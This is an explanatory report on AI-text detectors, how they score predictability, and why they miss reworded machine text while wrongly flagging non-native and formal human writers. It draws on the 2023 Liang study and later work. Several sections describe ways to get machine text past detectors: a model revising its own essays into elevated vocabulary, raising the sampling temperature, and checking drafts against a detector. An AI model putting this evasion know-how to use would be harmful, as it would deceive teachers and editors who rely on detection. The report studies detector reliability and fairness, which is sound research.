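# Rewording machine-written text to escape detection, and the bias of detectors against non-native English writers

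## What do detectors of machine-written text measure?

A detector is software that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. It can miss machine-written text, or it can flag text written by a person, who may then be wrongly accused of cheating. Lowering the score needed to flag a text catches more machine-written text but also flags more human writing.

Schools are among the main users of detectors. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of US public school teachers in grades six to twelve used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. Universities may be moving the other way. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that American institutions are turning away from the tools. Editors use detectors to screen submissions, and *Your writing was flagged as AI.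 What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say they were falsely accused and don't know what triggered the software.

Detectors fairly often miss machine-written text and flag human text as machine-written. DeJager cites a study of 14 detectors, which missed about 20% of unedited machine texts, about 52% of those a person had edited, and 71% of those a machine had paraphrased. The worst detector in that study flagged half of the human texts. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native writers of English.

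### Probability and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "1, 2, 3," nearly all of the probability falls on "4". To write, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Software can also run the same calculation on a finished text, whoever wrote it, and look up the probability of each token given the ones before it.

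Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the text's perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to about 6.3, so a single unlikely word can change the score of a short text a lot.

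Text with more predictable wording has lower perplexity, and machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured this gap in Czech. The logarithm of perplexity averaged 2.14 for passages from the model GPT-4o and 3.30 for the corresponding published human writing (perplexities of about 8.5 and 27). But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. These human-written abstracts were much closer to the machine passages than to the other human writing, so no single cut-off suits every kind of writing.

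### Scores of raw predictability

The oldest detectors use these probabilities with little processing. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability per token, or the negative logarithm of perplexity. Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates, ordered by probability, rather than the probability itself. The detector averages the logarithms of these ranks, and a low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

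*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word by its rank in a language model's predictions. A word is green if it was among the ten most likely, yellow if among the top hundred, red if among the top thousand, and purple otherwise. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow because text generators tend to sample from the top of the list to keep the output fluent, whereas people choose lower-ranked words more often. In the paper's samples, human writers used words from outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as the machine sources did. With the colours, 35 students' accuracy at spotting generated text rose from 54% to 72%.

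Raw predictability is still a fairly weak signal. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) classified texts by whether their total probability passed a threshold. This method got 83% to 85% of texts right when the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 chose each token from its 40 most likely options. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs got 93% right.

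Perplexity is an unreliable sign of machine writing partly because a detector doesn't see the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that GPT-4 wrote when asked about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The passage is predictable to a model that has the request. Without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pairing, and the passage's perplexity was well above the average for human writing.

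### Scores that compare

Later detectors avoid this problem by testing whether a text is predictable *for the kind of text it is*. This requires a comparison, and the three best-known of these detectors differ mainly in what they compare the text with.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare the text with altered copies of itself. A second model blanks out short spans, about 15% of the words, and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. It does this around a hundred times. The detector then takes the log-probability of the original $x$ and subtracts the average over the copies $\tilde{x}$:

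$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Text written by a model is probably near a local peak in probability, where almost any change makes it less likely, so $d$ is clearly positive. Human text is not at such a peak, so changes raise its probability about as often as they lower it, and $d$ stays near zero.

DetectGPT is slow because it uses a hundred rewrites of each passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the passage fixed and samples other tokens the model could have put at each position. It then measures how many standard deviations the log-probability of the actual text lies above the average for those alternatives. Human passages score around 0 and machine passages around 3, and the calculation runs about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

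Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, compares the text with the predictions of a second, closely related model:

$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}(s)}$$

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are to the other. On an unusual subject both rise, so the ratio stays about the same. Human text averages about 1. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the 0.901 threshold, so the detector correctly classified it as machine text.

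These detectors and the raw scores all work from the probabilities a language model assigns, without training on labelled examples, and are usually called likelihood-based. They measure a text's typicality, which is how closely it resembles what a language model would predict, and not who wrote it. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the Binoculars score estimates how likely it is that a similar language model *could* have produced the text. Either a person or a machine can write text that is typical or untypical. The US Constitution, for example, scored 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, because language models have more or less memorised it.

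### Trained classifiers

In the other main approach, developers train a neural network on many texts labelled human or machine, instead of using the probabilities. Solaiman and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a language model built to fill in missing words, and their detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. But a version trained on text that GPT-2 had generated with one setting for choosing tokens could fall to around 50%, no better than guessing, on text generated with another.

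Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes Pangram and GPTZero as closed-source classifiers, with GPTZero working sentence by sentence. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how their company, Pangram, trains its detector. It starts with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and has language models write counterparts that match some of them in content. After a first round of training, it runs the detector over the human documents, finds those wrongly flagged as machine-written, and adds them, with new machine counterparts, to the next round. Emi and Spero avoid perplexity partly because human documents that a model has memorised can be mistaken for machine text, and partly because GPT-4's output was hard to detect using probabilities from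 weaker models.

It is harder to say what a trained classifier measures, since nobody chose the features. It is not necessarily perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues checked whether detector scores followed perplexity among texts of the same origin, and concluded that current detectors work effectively without it. A classifier could still measure some other form of typicality, based on how closely a text resembles the machine texts in the training set in the network's internal representation.

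Two further methods need the cooperation of the model's provider. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider builds into the model's word choices so that it can recognise the output later. Retrieval detection searches the provider's stored outputs for one with the same meaning as the text being checked.

### Counting the errors

Every detector in these families gives a text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. The false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, depends on that choice. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors in their off-the-shelf configurations on academic manuscripts that non-native writers of English had produced between 2018 and 2022. On the same documents, the false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank.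 Log-rank flagged every manuscript, so at least its threshold was badly placed.

To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each detector's threshold so that 1% of human texts score above it, then report the percentage of machine texts that do, called the detection rate at 1% false positives. The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

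AUROC can look excellent in a detector that is nearly useless for accusing anybody. Here are invented scores from two detectors, each run on 100 human texts and 10 machine texts:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 95 below 0.50; the other five at 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 | 50 below 0.30 and 50 between 0.30 and 0.50 |
| Machine texts | eight at 0.70, two at 0.97 | seven at 0.80, three at 0.30 |
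| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Pairing each of 100 human texts with each of 10 machine texts gives 1,000 pairs. Detector A scores the machine text higher in 960 of them. But five human texts score very high, so flagging only one of them requires a threshold above 0.92, which eight of the machine texts don't reach. Detector B scores the machine text higher in only 850 pairs because it does no better than chance on three machine texts, but it easily catches the other seven.

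Real detectors can also have similar AUROCs but catch very different shares of machine text at a low false positive rate. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found an AUROC of 0.874 for RADAR, a trained classifier, and 0.854 for Binoculars. At a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 24% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 74%.

A strict threshold matters because most writers are honest. Suppose 50 essays in 1,000 are machine-written. A detector with a 9% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 86 of the 950 human-written essays, so most of the essays it flags are human-written even if it catches every machine-written one. At a 1% rate, it wrongly flags nine or ten. Hans and colleagues think even 1% is too loose and report results at 0.01%.

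A 1% false-positive rate describes only the human texts used to set the threshold. When Shill and Nandi cut human documents to 50 words and kept RADAR's threshold the same, the detector flagged 61% of them as machine-written.

### Kinds of rewriting

Studies of rewording test quite different things under similar names, and their results don't transfer freely from one to another.

In the most common test, a second model paraphrases the machine text once. Shill and Nandi, who used this test, caution that their result applies only to a single pass by one general-purpose paraphraser. In repeated paraphrasing, the paraphraser rewords each new version again, so the wording drifts further from the original. In self-revision, the model that wrote the text also rewrites it.

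Word substitution only replaces individual words with synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. Shill and Nandi tested a version that changed about a fifth of the words. By their similarity measure, it preserved meaning better than paraphrase did (0.92 against 0.87).

In style imitation, a model writes in the manner of a particular author, working from samples of that author's prose. This isn't strictly rewording, since it doesn't require an earlier draft. It also goes further than asking for an unusual voice, which had little effect in tests by Hans and colleagues. Even when they asked for pirate talk, the detector Binoculars missed only about 1% more.

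A person may edit a machine's text by hand, as in the study of 14 detectors, or polish what another person wrote, which is ordinary practice in academic publishing and involves no machine authorship. Park and colleagues studied the second case with 135,389 pairs of manuscripts, before and after professional editing. Each pair had the same authors and content and differed only in its English. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.) On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false-positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

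## What did Liang and colleagues find in 2023?

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native writers comes from a small Stanford University study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran human and machine-written texts through seven detectors, had ChatGPT reword the texts, and ran them again. After the rewording, the detectors no longer flagged most of the human essays they had wrongly flagged before, but they also missed most of the machine-written ones.

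Liang and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and published it in the journal *Patterns* in July 2023. They describe it as a pilot study. Cell Press, the journal's publisher, called it a "peer-reviewed opinion paper" in a press release titled *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*.

### The essays and the detectors

For non-native writing, Liang and colleagues collected 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum. People had written them for the TOEFL (Test of English as a Foreign Language), which measures the English of non-native speakers. All the essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT can't have written them. For comparison, the researchers took 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old, from a Hewlett Foundation dataset. (Another version of the paper uses 70 US college admission essays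 for the comparison instead. The detectors were nearly perfect on those too.)

The seven detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. Liang and colleagues accessed them on March 15, 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Couch (2023), in *Prediction Data from GPT Detectors*, documents the study's data and explains that any score above 0.5 counted as a flag. The study therefore used the same cut-off for every detector instead of adjusting each one to the same false-positive rate.

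### How often the detectors were wrong

The seven detectors' false-positive rate averaged 61.22% on the TOEFL essays and 5.19% on the eighth-graders' essays. These figures come from Liang (2026), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, the lead author's dissertation, which reprints the study as a chapter. The *Patterns* version gives the first figure as 61.3%, as quoted in Rappler's *AI chat detectors discriminating against non native English writers*. The study's data support the lower figure. *Are GPT detectors fair?*, a reanalysis by the statistical software project tidymodels, counts 390 wrong verdicts out of 637 (seven detectors on 91 essays), or 61.22%.

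In the tidymodels analysis, all seven detectors had higher error rates on non-native writing than on native writing. The smallest gap was 46 percentage points, and Originality.AI's was 71. The native group in that analysis includes other human texts from the study as well as the 88 school essays, and Couch warns that some of the people labelled native may not be. Still, a few wrong labels seem unlikely to produce a gap of 46 points.

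Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay would have suspected nearly every writer.

All seven detectors were wrong about the same 18 essays. If they had made their mistakes independently, with the same average error rate, they would all have been wrong about three essays at most, so they were probably responding to something the 18 essays had in common. Because the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, a second one is a poor check on the first.

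### The link with perplexity

Liang and colleagues thought the common factor was perplexity. They measured it with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and found that the 18 unanimously flagged essays had lower perplexity than the other 73. The p-value was about 0.0001, meaning that a difference this large would turn up by chance about once in 10,000 tries if the two groups were alike. That number is best treated as rough, because the researchers say they used a paired test, which doesn't make sense for comparing 18 essays with 73 different ones.

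Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, so it isn't very surprising that their results correlated with GPT-2's probabilities. The finding fits the idea that these detectors tended to flag predictable wording as machine-written. It doesn't show that non-native writers in general write more predictably, since all 91 essays came from TOEFL test-takers.

To test the more general claim on professional writing, the researchers compared the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, all submitted two months before ChatGPT's release. Here "non-native" instead means based in a country where English isn't the native language. Abstracts by these authors had lower perplexity than those by authors in English-speaking countries (p = 0.035). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the papers' review ratings (p = 0.033), so it doesn't seem to come from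 weaker papers.

This is fairly weak evidence. The test was one-sided, looking only for lower perplexity among non-native authors. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With so many papers, a p-value of this size also implies a small gap, probably around a tenth of a standard deviation. Liang and colleagues report only perplexity for these abstracts, and a detector might not have flagged them.

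### Rewording the human essays in both directions

The comparison between the TOEFL and US essays can't show by itself that wording caused the difference in scores. The two groups of writers also differed in age, task and topic, any of which could have affected the scores.

The researchers also had ChatGPT reword both sets of essays. It enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to resemble a native speaker's and simplified the vocabulary of the US essays to resemble a non-native writer's. The researchers then ran the reworded essays through the detectors and compared the results with those for the originals.

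| | False-positive rate as written | Rate after rewording | Perplexity after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, vocabulary enriched | 61.22% | 11.77% | Higher |
| US essays, vocabulary simplified | 5.19% | 56.65% | Lower |

After enrichment, only one TOEFL essay was flagged as machine-written by all seven detectors, down from 18. After simplification, the detectors misclassified the US essays almost as often as they had misclassified the original TOEFL essays.

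The rewording experiment is much better evidence than the original comparison because it changed the essays' vocabulary but not their topics, the task or the writers' ages. If those had caused the whole gap, changing the words should have made little difference. The experiment also rules out the possibility that going through ChatGPT makes any text more likely (or less likely) to be flagged, since both sets went through ChatGPT and their error rates moved in opposite directions.

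The essays in the second row of the table were partly machine-written once ChatGPT had reworded them, so flagging them isn't plainly a mistake. Some of the rise from 5.19% to 56.65% may have come from detectors correctly picking up traces of ChatGPT. The study has no control in which ChatGPT reworded essays without simplifying the vocabulary, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the simpler words. The fall in the rate for the TOEFL essays is more convincing, since traces of ChatGPT should have pushed it up.

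Even after enrichment, the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays about twice as often as the unedited US ones, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. The rest could come from sentence structure, traces of ChatGPT, or some other difference between the two sets.

Liang and colleagues point out that non-native writers may therefore need to use AI tools to avoid being falsely accused of using AI.

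### Rewording the machine-written texts

If richer vocabulary gets a human essay past a detector, it should do the same for a machine-written one. The researchers tested this on two kinds of text, both generated by the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5.

The first was the US college admission essay. The researchers gave the model each of seven standard application questions ten times. Many responses were unusable, for instance because the model replied that it had no personal background to write about, which left 31 essays. The detectors did well on these at first, with detection rates of up to 100%. Then the researchers had the model revise its essays into more elevated language, and detection fell to at most 13%, or four of the 31 essays.

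In the second experiment, the model wrote scientific abstracts for the titles of 145 student projects from a Stanford course on language processing. Even before revision, these were harder to detect than the texts in the first experiment. The highest detection rate was 68%, which Liang and colleagues attributed partly to the abstracts' slightly higher perplexity. After a similar revision, the highest rate was 28%. In both experiments, revision clearly raised perplexity, with p-values far smaller than those for any of the human texts.

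Each of these top rates comes from whichever detector did best at that stage, which may not have been the same one before and after revision. Even so, none of the seven detectors caught more than 13% of the revised admission essays. The model revised its own draft only once, without a specialised paraphraser or feedback from the detectors. Someone who could check each draft against a detector would presumably have evaded detection more often.

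After revision, at most 13% of the machine-written admission essays set off a detector, while the detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays written by people. The comparison is rough because the texts were of different kinds, but a text's vocabulary seems to have affected these detectors' results more than whether a machine wrote it.

### Weaknesses of the study

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, but this is less of a problem for the main result because the gap between the groups was 56 points. Even if the seven detectors had always agreed, so that their 637 verdicts were only as informative as 91, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 10 points either way.

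The bigger problem is that ninety-one essays from one Chinese forum can't represent all non-native writers of English. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* describes the writers as Chinese students, which seems a safe guess, so the study mainly compares Chinese writers with American ones. Someone whose first language is Spanish or Yoruba may write English that is predictable in different ways, or not especially predictable at all. The TOEFL is also a timed exam, and people who prepare for it may practise stock phrases. Such phrases would be very predictable to a language model, whoever used them.

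The eighth-graders in the comparison group are not an obvious match for people taking the TOEFL, many of whom are applying to universities. Younger writers may use simpler words and so get flagged more, which would make the result stronger, but they also misspell words and write meandering sentences, which can raise perplexity and make flagging less likely. The study can't separate these effects. The 70 admission essays in the other version of the paper help a little, since older students wrote them and the detectors rarely flagged them. But those essays came from websites that publish successful examples, so they are probably unusually polished, and Liang and colleagues write only that native speakers "presumably" wrote them.

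Their choice of detectors also limits the result. Liang and colleagues note that most of the seven ran on GPT-2, which was already four years old, and that newer models might perform differently. They left out DetectGPT, which compares a text with altered copies of itself, because it takes far more computing power and few people used it. They also did not test Turnitin, which many universities use. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) reports that a teacher, Hahn, noticed Turnitin flagging international students more often than others, but that is one person's impression from one semester.

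Because the cut-off was fixed at 0.5, the results also don't show whether stricter thresholds would have cleared the TOEFL essays. Some evidence suggests they wouldn't have cleared all of them. Silge (2023), in *Classification metrics for #TidyTuesday GPT detectors*, calculated the detectors' log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. A detector that gave every text a score of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. The average was 3.60 on the non-native essays and 0.12 on native writing. An average as high as 3.60 requires at least some scores very close to 1, and a slightly higher threshold would not have cleared those essays.

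### The authors' conclusions and the retellings

Liang and colleagues' main recommendation is against using detectors to evaluate people or in education, which they "strongly caution" against, particularly for work by non-native speakers. They also urge developers to stop relying on perplexity alone, and suggest watermarks and comparison methods like DetectGPT's. James Zou, the senior author, said in the Cell Press release that training detectors on more diverse writing might help, which suggests he did not think the bias was permanent.

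They are more careful about the cause, calling limited vocabulary "one possible explanation" for the gap and writing that detectors "may" penalise writers with a narrower range of expression. Times Higher Education quotes a bolder claim, that the design of many detectors "inherently discriminates against non-native authors". An experiment on seven products on one date can't show that the discrimination is inherent. Liang is also firmer in the introduction to the 2026 dissertation than in the original study, writing that the experiments "demonstrate" the cause.

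The most common error in other people's accounts of the study concerns the 89 essays (97.8%) that at least one of the seven detectors flagged. The Cell Press release attributes nearly 98% to a single detector, and MultiLingual's *The false promise of generative AI detectors* repeats the mistake. This makes one unnamed product sound extremely inaccurate, when the figure is actually the share of essays that would fail if they had to pass all seven.

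Later publications have also repeated the 61% figure without its context. In June 2026, SilentRoom Journal's *You Didn't Use AI. The Detector Says You Did. Now What?* reported that detectors had flagged "61% of real human essays", without giving the year or mentioning that the essays were by non-native English writers. The rate for the TOEFL and US essays combined was about 34%, and that figure depends on how many essays of each kind the researchers collected. A 2026 systematic review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, states in the present tense that the error rate for non-native students' essays is more than 50%.

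*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still opens with the 91 essays, which remain a good example of how a detector can go wrong but are a poor guide to current error rates. Even in June 2023, before *Patterns* published the study, the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat (2023) judged that later detectors could quite possibly reduce this particular bias and that evasion by editing would be the longer-lasting problem. Working Educators maintains that most commercial detectors still show the bias three years on. But GPTZero, one of the seven original products, reports that its version 5.0 flags none of the 91 essays, though any developer could have tuned a detector to pass them because they have been public since 2023.

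## Why do the same scores miss reworded machine text and accuse human writers?

A detector that relies on predictable wording to identify machine text can miss that text once someone rewords it so that it is no longer predictable. For the same reason, it can accuse people who write predictably without a machine's help.

In an invented example, a language model writes a four-word sentence, choosing words to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. These multiply to 0.04, so the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.04, or about 2.24. The detector flags anything with a perplexity below 3, so it correctly flags this sentence. Someone then replaces the second word with a rarer synonym, which has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.4. A student who is still learning English writes a different sentence using familiar words.

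| Sentence | Word probabilities | Product | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's draft | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.25 | 0.04 | 2.24 | Flagged |
| Machine's draft with one word replaced | 0.5, 0.05, 0.8, 0.25 | 0.005 | 3.76 | Passes |
| Learner's own sentence | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.24 | Flagged |

The detector misses the reworded machine sentence and flags the learner's. (The example ignores that changing one word also changes the probabilities of the words after it.) A different threshold wouldn't fix this. The machine's draft and the learner's sentence have the same score, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. Raising the threshold to 4 would catch the reworded sentence, but it would also flag more human writers.

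### The missing denominator

Predictable wording is evidence of machine authorship only if a person was less likely to write the same thing. So the right score is a ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{machine})}{P(x \mid \text{human})}$$

Suppose the people whose work this detector checks would write the machine's draft with probability 0.01 and the learner's sentence with probability 0.04. The ratios are then 0.04/0.01 = 4 for the machine's draft and 0.04/0.04 = 1 for the learner's sentence. If a teacher believes that 5% of submissions are machine-written, a ratio of 4 should raise the teacher's estimate for that text to about 17%. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way and should leave the estimate at 5%.

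Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that the best possible score is the ratio of the probability that the model would write a text to the probability that a person would. At any given false-positive rate, no other test catches more machine text. Raw predictability uses only the first probability, which amounts to assuming that people are equally likely to write any sentence.

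The ratio helps the learner more than it helps detect reworded text. If a person's probability of writing the reworded sentence is still 0.01, its ratio is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, and even the ideal test would lean towards a human author. To do better, the developer would have to base the numerator on machine text *after* rewording, which would require knowing how people reword it.

Nobody can calculate the denominator exactly, because nobody has the probability distribution of human writing. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that no single distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write too differently to be treated as samples from one source. If a developer estimated the denominator from newspapers, in which the learner's sentence had a probability of only 0.005, the learner's ratio would be 8, and the sentence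 would look more machine-written than the machine's.

The problem is easier when a detector handles only one kind of text. Schnell points to detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for graduate school applicants. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

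General-purpose detectors have to approximate the missing denominator, and Koike and colleagues show that the comparison methods can all be read as ways of doing so. Binoculars uses the second model's predictions. DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT use the average over the altered versions, assuming that rewording a text changes its probability less for human writers than for the model. None of these methods estimates how the particular people under suspicion write, so they can only partly correct the score.

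Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested whether the missing denominator matters in practice by measuring how often each score rated formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing. An unbiased score would do so half the time. The rate was 0.907 for log-rank and 0.675 for log-likelihood, but 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT, so the last two leaned the other way. When Smirnov added the denominator back to plain log-likelihood step by step, the bias against formal writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

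In a second version of the test, Smirnov replaced the approximate denominator with a real one from a copy of GPT-2 trained further on human writing. The AUROC for telling machine text from formal student essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907. Smirnov reports the weighting that worked best, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but this is still the most direct evidence for the ratio argument because the numerator stayed the same.

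The ratio also explains why detectors can flag memorised texts such as the US Constitution. Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same ratio is the best test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Binoculars was the best method they tried for this, although its developers built it to detect machine writing. When Hans and colleagues ran it on 11 famous texts, it flagged three as machine-written.

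### Typicality inside trained classifiers

This need not apply to trained classifiers, which aren't explicitly designed to measure predictability, but Smirnov argues that they mostly measure it anyway.

Developers usually build such a detector by training an existing language model further. Smirnov claims that the original model already represents how typical a text is, with machine text towards the typical end. According to this claim, the further training mainly amplifies this signal instead of learning a new boundary between human and machine text.

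To test this, Smirnov fitted a very simple classifier to the internal representation of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model that had not yet been trained as a detector. On text from language models that the classifier had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.752. Full detector training raised this to 0.831, so about three quarters of the trained detector's advantage over chance (0.5) on unfamiliar models was present before that training. Smirnov also split the trained detector's signal into the inherited part and the part added by training. On unseen models, the inherited part scored between 0.72 and 0.86, and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60.

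When Smirnov compared machine and human texts that had the same internal typicality, detection of text from unseen models dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, close to guessing. Matching the texts on perplexity instead lowered it only to 0.83, so perplexity is a poor measure of whatever the classifier uses. For a familiar source, *New York Times* articles like those in the training data, detection stayed at 0.99 even after matching on typicality, so the classifier had evidently learned other clues there.

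Smirnov also changed typicality directly. Language models choose unlikely words more often at higher temperature settings, and raising the temperature made 86 of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught pass as human. Making human text more typical had the opposite effect. A light grammar correction raised the scores of non-native writers' essays by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the rise for native writing that was already fluent. The same kind of edit barely changed the scores of clean journalism, which suggests that the gain in typicality raised the essays' scores, not the editing itself. That control is imperfect, because an editor finds little to change in clean text and so leaves few traces.

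The detector often mistook careful native writers for machines. It gave the median formal student essay a 99.5% chance of being machine-written, and the median high-temperature machine text 10.5%. This comparison is extreme, because few people generate text at such high temperatures. But at its default threshold, the detector also flagged 33.5% of professional journalism and 70% of the formal essays. Smirnov found the same pattern in Chinese and in Python code.

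In this account, "typicality" no longer means perplexity. Smirnov measures it inside each detector's own representation, so another researcher can't compute it from the text alone. This makes the theory harder to refute than the older claim that detectors flag low perplexity.

### Fairness against reach

Smirnov concludes that a classifier cannot both catch text from unfamiliar models and be fair to people who write formally, because both depend on the same signal.

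The argument starts from a premise: for human text, the detector's score depends only on typicality. Setting a threshold on the score is then the same as setting one on typicality. If the operator insists on catching 90% of machine text, that fixes the threshold, and the threshold fixes the false-positive rate for every group of writers. No recalibration can lower one group's rate without also lowering the detection rate. For writers of formal prose,

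$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{formal}} \ge \mathrm{TPR} - \delta$$

where TPR is the share of machine texts caught and $\delta$ measures how well typicality separates machine text from formal human text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If $\delta$ is 0.4, catching 90% of machine text means wrongly flagging at least half of the formal human texts.

The proof is sound, but its premise seems to hold only for some detectors. Smirnov's own largest detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, is an exception. It flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold, but recalibration cut this to 16% while it still caught 90% of machine text.

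The ELECTRA detector fits the premise better, because to catch 90% of text from unseen models, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections. That figure was only 13% when the human and machine texts came from the same domain. Smirnov tried six families of technical fixes on three architectures, and none removed the problem without losing detection of new models. Some shifted the errors to other writers. One cut the false-positive rate on formal essays to 14% but raised it to 80% on essays by learners of English.

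Smirnov also compared 56 detectors already in use, and none did well at both catching text from unseen models and being fair to formal human prose. Detectors that were better at the first tended to be worse at the second (Spearman rank correlation of -0.85).

This correlation probably overstates the trade-off, because Smirnov left out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures. Leaving out such cases creates a negative correlation even between unrelated measures. If two unrelated measures were spread evenly and someone deleted every case in the bottom half of both, the rest would have a correlation of about -0.33. The reported correlation of -0.85 is much stronger, so there is likely a real trade-off, but it may be weaker than that figure suggests. The claim that no detector does well on both measures also holds only narrowly, since one detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on unseen models and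 a fairness score of 0.4955, just below the threshold of 0.5.

The problem is also worse in some detectors than in others. When Smirnov set eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human writing, the four strongest flagged 71% to 98% of formal essays, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

Smirnov did find one way to avoid the trade-off, which is to train the detector on formal human writing labelled as human. This training data has to cover every group whose writing will be checked, because adding examples from one group can raise the false-positive rate for another. Commercial developers with large collections of human text can do much of this, and the near-zero false-positive rates measured for some of their products are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off.

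### Formal writers and learners

Smirnov's results suggest that detectors are not always biased against non-native writers. When set to catch 90% of machine text, the ELECTRA detector wrongly flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native writers and 7.1% of scientific papers. The rate was about 0.1% for exam essays by learners of English, transcripts of African American English and text in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. On this evidence, learners of English, who fared worst in 2023, are now among the writers least likely to be wrongly flagged.

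Al Ali and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Learners' limited vocabulary tends to make their writing more predictable, but their mistakes make it less predictable. Which effect is larger depends on the language and the learner. The 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study had an average log-perplexity of 2.50, against 2.99 for the American schoolchildren's essays. In Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong, non-native writers averaged 3.48 and native schoolchildren 3.19. Writing by more proficient learners of Czech had lower perplexity than writing by less proficient ones.

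This fits Smirnov's grammar experiment. Learners may be most at risk when they have removed all their mistakes but still rely on a small stock of common words and phrases, like the learner in the invented example. If so, following the advice to proofread carefully would make a false accusation more likely, at least with this sort of detector.

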